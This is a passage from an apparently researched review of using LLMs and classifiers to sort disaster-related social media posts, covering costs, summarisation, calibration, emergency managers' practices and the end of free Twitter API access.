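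This method's main advantage is its low cost at high volume. GPT-4o classified 6,463 tweets for $17.83, or about 0.28 cents each. Sorting the 4.9 million Sandy tweets that AIDR's developers had collected would therefore cost about $13,500. That is cheap compared with nearly 37,000 hours of human labelling, but at Sandy's peak of 16,000 tweets a minute, GPT-4o would cost $44 a minute. The team also used a discounted service for jobs that can wait, so immediate answers would cost more. BERTweet can process the stream cheaply once it has learned from a few thousand of GPT-4o's labels. Ativo and colleagues estimate the total at $36 per disaster, with less than an hour of training on eight powerful processors.

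### Summaries, and what an LLM adds from memory

OCHA's staff wanted an overview of Typhoon Haiyan rather than a list of labelled tweets. LLMs can write such overviews, which older classifiers could not do. CrisisFACTS (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023) followed Incident Streams and tests this task. Each system receives posts and news articles about a disaster, along with a list of questions responders might ask, and produces a summary for each day. For Hurricane Florence in 2018, *DQNC2S* (2024) lists 51 questions and 180,286 pieces of text over 15 days. *Where did you get that?* (2025) compares the task to a FEMA analyst's job of reporting on a continuing disaster.

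In a 2023 evaluation, a system based on Meta's LLaMA model had a recall of 0.16, twice the average of 0.08 for all systems, according to *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024). It still missed most of the information it was meant to find. Newer models probably miss less, but no summary can include a village from which nobody posted. A well-written summary gives no sign of such a gap, which would be visible on a map as an empty area.

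A summary can also contain information that was not in the posts. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, tested this with much newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3. They asked the models to find causes and effects in posts about Hurricanes Harvey and Irma, choosing from a fixed list of variables, and compared the answers with causal links documented in official reports on the two storms.

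GPT-5.5 had an F1 of 0.71 for Irma when given ordinary disaster posts. The researchers then gave it 677 posts people had marked as uninformative and turned off outside search. These posts contained no evidence for any links, but GPT-5.5 still produced some, and its F1 fell only to 0.58. Every link matched the official reports, so the model must have drawn on what it had learned in training about Irma or hurricanes in general. Grok 4.3 did much the same for Irma but returned no links from the uninformative posts about Harvey.

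An analyst reading GPT-5.5's answers about Irma would have found nothing wrong with them. In a new hurricane, the same behavior could produce a link that is true of most hurricanes but not of that one, and there would be no official report yet to compare it with. Each statement in a summary should therefore cite the posts it came from, so that the analyst can check it.

The result also casts doubt on scores from HumAID, which covers disasters up to 2019 and has been public since 2021. Later LLMs may have been trained on news about those disasters, or even on the labelled tweets. Leaving a disaster out of the fine-tuning data does not make it new to such a model. The safest test would use a disaster that began after the model's training data ended.

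### How sure the software is

A rescue service that chooses a threshold by weighing the harm from misses against the harm from false alarms needs reliable probabilities. Ativo and colleagues measured reliability with the *expected calibration error*, the average gap between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model is 85 per cent confident in a group of answers and 75 per cent of them are right, the gap for that group is 0.10. With ten labels per category, the method that used GPT-4o's labels had an error of 0.16. A self-training method that mixes pairs of tweets to reduce overconfidence had an error of 0.07, but its macro-F1 was lower (0.53 against 0.62). Both calibration errors are averages over all the answers, so neither shows whether a model can distinguish a probability of 0.2 per cent from one of 0.02 per cent, which is necessary when searching for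 rare rescue requests.

Fine-tuning can make the problem worse. In Han and colleagues' tests, the original Llama model averaged 98 per cent confidence in its right answers and 86 per cent in its wrong ones. After fine-tuning, it averaged 97 per cent confidence in its wrong answers, less than two points below its average for right ones. Sending the least confident cases to a volunteer, as AIDR does, would catch few of the fine-tuned model's mistakes.

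A different approach is to have an LLM judge whether a report is believable. Douglas, Delos Reyes and Kitamoto (2026), in *LLM-based uncertainty assessment of social media situational signals for crisis reporting*, used Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, to do this for tweets about six earthquakes. The model received each tweet with official estimates of the shaking, deaths and economic losses. It rated the tweet's plausibility from 1 to 5 and its own confidence in that rating from 0 to 100. The researchers repeated this three times with different amounts of randomness and averaged the results. They then sorted the tweets into four groups, such as plausible with low confidence, and had the model write a separate report on each group.

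Many of the confidence ratings were 100, a known tendency of LLMs. Douglas and colleagues measured how widely the ratings were spread, but did not check whether tweets with high ratings were true more often. The ratings varied more than if every tweet had received the same score. Random ratings would vary even more, so the spread does not show that the ratings are useful.

The researchers give an example of how their method could go wrong. In March 2025 a magnitude 7.7 earthquake in Myanmar brought down one high-rise in Bangkok, far from the epicentre, but did little structural damage to the rest of the city. Estimates for the whole region would have made the first reports of the collapse look implausible. An agency that used such ratings to decide what to ignore would have ranked those reports near the bottom.

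## Emergency managers as users, and the loss of free access to Twitter data

A classifier's output is useful only if someone at the agency has time to read it. In the United States, local governments respond to most disasters first, and their emergency management agencies often have few staff. Argonne National Laboratory's *Emergency Management Organizational Structures, Staffing, and Capacity Study* (2025) invited 7,164 local jurisdictions to take part, and 1,689 agencies responded, according to ProPublica. More than half of them had one permanent full-time employee or none. Many directors had other duties, and a notable share were volunteers. Watching social media around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees.

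### What agencies use social media for

For *Engage and Mobilize!* (2025), Purohit, Buntain and colleagues surveyed emergency professionals in the United States and Europe and then interviewed 11 of them. They analysed 153 responses from March to September 2022. Forty-seven per cent of respondents worked in the United States and 36 per cent in Portugal. About half belonged to emergency management or civil protection agencies, and most of the others to health, fire and similar services. The researchers recruited through professional mailing lists and LinkedIn, so people interested in social media were probably more likely to answer. Some questions received as few as 83 answers.

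More than 75 per cent of respondents said their agency used social media daily or weekly, but much of that use was publishing. Public communication made up a third of the answers about purpose, monitoring during an incident 24 per cent and continuous monitoring under 20 per cent. These figures seem to be shares of all answers, because with the remaining options they add up to about 100 per cent, so the share of agencies that monitor may be higher.

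The tools were simple. Over 30 per cent of the answers named Hootsuite or TweetDeck, which display several accounts and searches side by side. Others named Dataminr, which sells alerts about breaking events, or WebEOC, which emergency operations centres use to manage incidents. None of the tools Purohit and colleagues list from these answers came from research projects such as AIDR.

European services had followed a similar path. The *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, describes EmerGent, a project that surveyed emergency services in 2014 and 2017. Their use of social media grew, most of all for sending information to the public, but very few services collected posts extensively. The project also studied eight organisations that did. Staff at some of them found the commercial program Coosto easy to use, but its makers had designed it mainly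 for marketing, not for finding timely reports in an emergency. Staff also had trouble choosing search terms. EmerGent had a reason to stress these problems because it was building its own software, but de Jong had found the same trouble with search terms among Twitcident's customers.

### The obstacles during a shift

The dispatcher is the first person who could use a witness's post, but has the least time to look for it. Bergstrand and Stenmark (2016), in *Leveraging Bystander Reports in Emergency Response Work*, interviewed 12 Swedish emergency professionals, only two of whom had used social media in operational work. In the first minutes, an operator has to question callers, send out units, update the units' status and plan for the next alarm. Someone else would have to search for posts, and managers seldom have anyone to spare.

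After a tram collision in Gothenburg, an off-duty ambulance coordinator took the initiative to ask on his private Twitter account whether anyone knew what had happened. Many of his followers were commuters because he often tweeted about commuting. Within minutes they sent him photographs showing damage mainly to the front of one carriage, which he emailed to the coordination centre. He did not pass on one passenger's estimate that six people were injured. In fact, 38 went to hospital, all but two with minor injuries.

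The people Bergstrand and Stenmark interviewed generally preferred pictures to text, because a professional can judge the damage from a picture without relying on a stranger's description. Most classifiers for disaster posts, however, process only text. The interviews took place before AI-generated photographs became common, so pictures now need checking too.

Verification also takes staff time. In the survey by Purohit and colleagues, the most serious barrier was a lack of staff or management support in 36 per cent of answers and unverified information in 29 per cent. One county planner described contacting people who had posted without a location to ask where they were. Some refused because they did not want to tell the government.

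In a 2010 survey for the American Red Cross, 80 per cent of the general population expected national emergency agencies to monitor social media so that they could respond promptly. *Social Media and Emergency Management* raises, but does not settle, the question of whether responders are liable for leaving requests for help unanswered. Courts in many US states hold that emergency services owe a duty to the public as a whole, not to any one person. They make exceptions, for example when an official has promised help and the person has relied on the promise. A reply such as "help is on the way" could therefore carry more legal risk than silence. Software that records every alert would also make it harder for an agency to claim it never saw a plea. Some managers may conclude that it is legally safer not to monitor social media.

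Passing the work to digital volunteers doesn't remove the risk. US Good Samaritan laws protect people who stop to help in an emergency, but legal research cited in the same chapter found that these laws don't cover digital volunteers, because they go looking for situations where they can help.

Rules on publishing and record-keeping slow down emergency managers who want to reply. A US public information officer needs the incident commander's permission before releasing information, which is awkward when a false report is spreading quickly. Some officers correct mistakes online without authorisation. An agency's posts and the replies to them may also be public records that staff must keep. The county planner could not remove a graphic video that someone had posted under one of the agency's messages, because agency policy and Twitter's design both prevented it. The video remained the only reply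 for weeks, so the staff kept posting until it moved out of sight.

Privacy is harder to handle with a fixed rule. The Swedish coordinator used his private account partly because he could not predict what would happen if he used an official one to ask for pictures. Bystanders might have published photographs of injured people.

Once an agency has found a useful post, it has to fit the post into its ordinary work. Some US jurisdictions still rely on fax machines to report to one another, according to Purohit and colleagues, so a program that maps a tweet does not send it to the neighbouring county. Staff in the Dutch response room that tried Twitcident also needed new routines before they could use its data.

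### Rumours, replies and pictures of the water

Emergency managers still see value in social media, but often for different purposes from those researchers have worked on. The survey asked about four ways it could improve situational awareness, and a majority rated three of them very highly, including judging the extent of a disaster and its impact. The exception was working out what victims need, which is the purpose of systems such as VictimFinder.

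Local agencies in particular valued social media for correcting errors in news coverage. During Hurricane Sandy, one person invented reports that the New York Stock Exchange was under three feet of water and that the governor was trapped in Manhattan, and news media repeated them. An official can notice such a rumour from a few posts, so a search that misses many relevant posts may be good enough. The official can then correct it with one public message, without knowing anyone's address.

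Replies can also show whether people have understood a warning. Agencies used to publish a message, give people time to respond, read a selection of the replies and decide what to say next. Each round took hours or days. The people Purohit and colleagues interviewed described a faster exchange, which can also become too large to manage. During wildfires in Turkey, one response centre received 20,000 comments, some from people asking for help and others from people giving thanks after it arrived.

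Pictures are useful during floods because they show how deep the water is and whether it has entered houses. The county planner's agency used them to find many more flooded places than residents had reported. In the United States, trained members of Community Emergency Response Teams send photographs of conditions to their fire departments, which pass them to transport officials. These reports need less checking because the agency knows who sent them. European agencies work similarly with Virtual Operations Support Teams, groups of trusted digital volunteers who monitor social media for them.

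### Are the tweets too late?

Santoni and Rufat (2021), in *How fast is fast enough?*, doubt that tweets can help in the first minutes. The French government had discontinued its mobile warning app after failures and delays, then signed agreements with Twitter, Facebook and Google on crisis communication. Santoni and Rufat examined what Twitter would have offered during the terrorist attacks in Paris in 2015 and in Brussels and Nice in 2016. They collected tweets containing the ten most common keywords for each event and read by hand those from the first 15 minutes, which is about how long French crews take on average to reach an emergency.

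| Attack | Tweets in first 15 minutes | About the attack | First related tweet, minutes | First-hand witnesses | First official tweet, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stade de France, Paris | 865 | 29 | 1 | 15 | 118 |
| Street shootings, Paris | 788 | 24 | 8 | 10 | 115 |
| Bataclan, Paris | 1,317 | 17 | 9 | 3 | 95 |
| Zaventem airport, Brussels | 82 | 43 | 3 | 12 | 70 |
| Maelbeek station, Brussels | 10,180 | 632 | 4 | 9 | 54 |
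| Nice | 30 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 79 |

(The article's text gives other times for the first tweet about the Paris shootings, 3 minutes, and about Nice, 13 minutes.)

The long delays in the last column are for officials' warnings to the public. The press tweeted about each attack sooner, within 17 to 62 minutes. Witnesses were much faster, so the main difficulty with incoming reports was how few there were. After the Maelbeek bombing, nine witnesses were tweeting among people discussing the airport attack, which had happened an hour earlier. At five seconds a tweet, one person would need 14 hours to read all 10,180 tweets.

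A classifier could shorten that list. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it would show about 100 irrelevant tweets and at most nine from witnesses, which one person with no other duties could read in 15 minutes. Santoni and Rufat used no such software because emergency managers were not using it either. Their result therefore describes what staff could have done at the time, and staff with better tools might do more.

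In another respect, the test was easier than live monitoring, because the researchers knew which keywords had become common. An operator could not have known to search for "Bataclan" before the attack there. Even so, the researchers missed an early video of people running in Nice and the first picture from the station at Zaventem airport. The people who posted them did not understand what was happening and used none of the keywords. Many of the other early pictures already showed police or rescue crews at the scene.

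The time gains reported for other events, such as the 40 minutes at Pukkelpop and the four hours expected of CrisisTracker, mostly compare Twitter with the news, not emergency calls. The tweets about Bellevue Hospital during Sandy are better evidence, because health officials read them while patients were still in the building. The French argument is strong for sending the first crew to a short attack in one place, but in a storm or flood that lasts for days, a report that arrives an hour late can still change a decision. Santoni and Rufat accept that larger disasters might produce more first-hand reports, but they expect delays at least as long.

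Telephone lines can fail during a crisis. The Paris fire brigade tweeted at 11:29 p.m. that distress calls had flooded its lines. During the Brussels attacks, the Belgian crisis centre told people to text or use social media instead of calling. Yet official accounts in Paris answered almost no questions, and those in Brussels could not keep up. Agencies that direct callers to social media need staff to read the messages they post there.

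### The end of the free API

Twitcident, CrisisTracker and AIDR all depended on Twitter's API, and by 2021 Twitter also let academics search its full archive. On February 2, 2023, a few months after Elon Musk had bought the company, Twitter announced that free access would end a week later. The earthquakes struck Turkey on February 6, while volunteers there were about to build tools that read tweets for addresses. Twitter postponed the deadline and introduced new plans that spring:

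| Plan in 2023 | Price per month | Posts a program could collect per month |
|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Practically none |
| Basic | $100 | 10,000 |
| Pro | $5,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Enterprise | Reportedly from about $42,000 | Set by contract |

At 446,000 tweets a day, the rate of CrisisTracker's Syrian pilot, the Basic allowance would last 32 minutes and the Pro allowance a little over two days. A county that tracked only its own place names could probably manage with the Basic plan in a quiet month, but it would run out of posts in a disaster.

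In May 2023 Twitter let verified government bodies and publicly owned services use the API free of charge to send weather alerts, transport updates and emergency notifications. This restored their automated warnings, but agencies still had to pay to collect the public's posts.

In August 2023 Twitter, by then renamed X, also limited TweetDeck to paying subscribers, about a year after respondents had named it among their main tools. Santoni and Rufat had collected their tweets with Twint, a program that copied results from Twitter's public search pages. In 2023 the company put those pages behind a login. Purohit and colleagues write that the restrictions on the API complicated the work of researchers and practitioners. Their survey took place in 2022, so its figures on tools predate these changes.

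Researchers can still test new classifiers on old collections such as HumAID, but collecting a comparable set from a new disaster now costs far more.

### Other platforms and the right to see their data

X still sells access to its data, and monitoring companies pass its limits on to their customers. Maltego's customers, for instance, had a quota for X data in 2026. Bluesky, a smaller network with a similar format, lets anyone read its stream of public posts for free. On Telegram, programs can read public channels but not private conversations. Much of the traffic on WhatsApp and WeChat is in private groups. A county official told Purohit and colleagues that the neighbourhood network Nextdoor was hard to search.

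An agency that monitored only Bluesky because access is free would miss residents who post elsewhere. Another county manager said that people's political views now influence which platform they use, and worried that an agency with an account on only one might seem to favour a party.

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to public posts for studying systemic risks in the EU. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access. The right covers only research, so a fire service cannot use it to get a live feed during a flood. Purohit and colleagues point to another EU law, the Data Act, which can allow emergency agencies to obtain data from companies during a disaster. A company has up to five working days to contest a request, which is too slow for a rescue but might be soon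 enough for planning repairs.

### AI products in 2025 and 2026

Agencies that can pay for data have many products to choose from. RAND's *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (2026) identified 1,179 products that use AI and are available for emergency management in the United States, covering preparedness, response and recovery. This count does not measure how many agencies use the products or whether anyone gets help sooner.

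The RAND report was one of three published together. According to StateScoop, a news site about technology in state government, all three concluded that the main obstacle was now agencies' lack of rules for using AI, ways to buy it and staff with the right skills, rather than the technology.

*To What Extent Should Emergency Managers Trust Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2025 case study from Virginia Tech, drew on workshops with American emergency managers and found most of them cautious about AI. They worried about bias and about systems whose reasoning they could not inspect. Haseley, Roy Basu and colleagues (2026), in *National Risk Study 2025*, quote a state official whose agency was "still trying to figure out how to even use AI" and was hesitating because the state legislature had not yet decided what it would allow.
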